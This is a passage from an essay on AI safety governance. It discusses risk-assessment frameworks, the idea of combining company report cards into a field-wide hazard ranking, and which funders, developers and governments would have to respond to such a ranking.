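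Several groups have proposed ways to put the assumptions in writing. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed techniques from other dangerous industries that AI companies could adopt. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, by Wisakanto and colleagues, sets out a method in which assessors go through the aspects of an AI system one by one, imagine how each could lead to harm, judge how severe and likely the harm would be, and collect the results in a report card. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, suggested that developers sort systems into numerical risk tiers. This would make it easier to compare risks with benefits, although the benefits remain hard to estimate.

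These methods assess one system at a time, so they would not show whether the field as a whole neglects a hazard. But if companies used the same scale, an outside group could combine their report cards into a ranking that relied less on experts' general impressions.

### Who would have to respond

No one is in charge of AI safety as a whole, so no one would be obliged to act on a ranking addressed to the whole field. The ranking would have to name the people who must respond to it, and different groups could be responsible for different parts.

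A ranking could most easily influence the priorities of a large charitable funder such as Coefficient Giving, because it can move grants from one hazard to another. The funder could publish the ranking it uses alongside its grants and explain the largest mismatches between the two. Since it also pays for much of the field, it should not choose the rankers.

Developers control most of the relevant models and data, but competition limits what each will promise alone. A government could require every large developer to respond to the same ranking, so that explaining a gap would not put one company at a disadvantage. This requirement would fit most easily into laws that already build on the companies' frameworks. It would have to require a specific reason, with evidence, or companies would soon learn to give the same vague answer every year.

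The most common reason for giving a high-ranked hazard low priority would probably be that somebody else is already working on it. This is often true and sometimes a good reason, as it was for the EPA and workers' exposure to chemicals. Outsiders would need a record of who is working on what, including inside companies, to check this claim, but they have only partial counts of papers, grants and laws. Without that record, every funder and developer could claim that the others were handling a hazard, and one that suited nobody's skills or interests could stay neglected however high it ranked.
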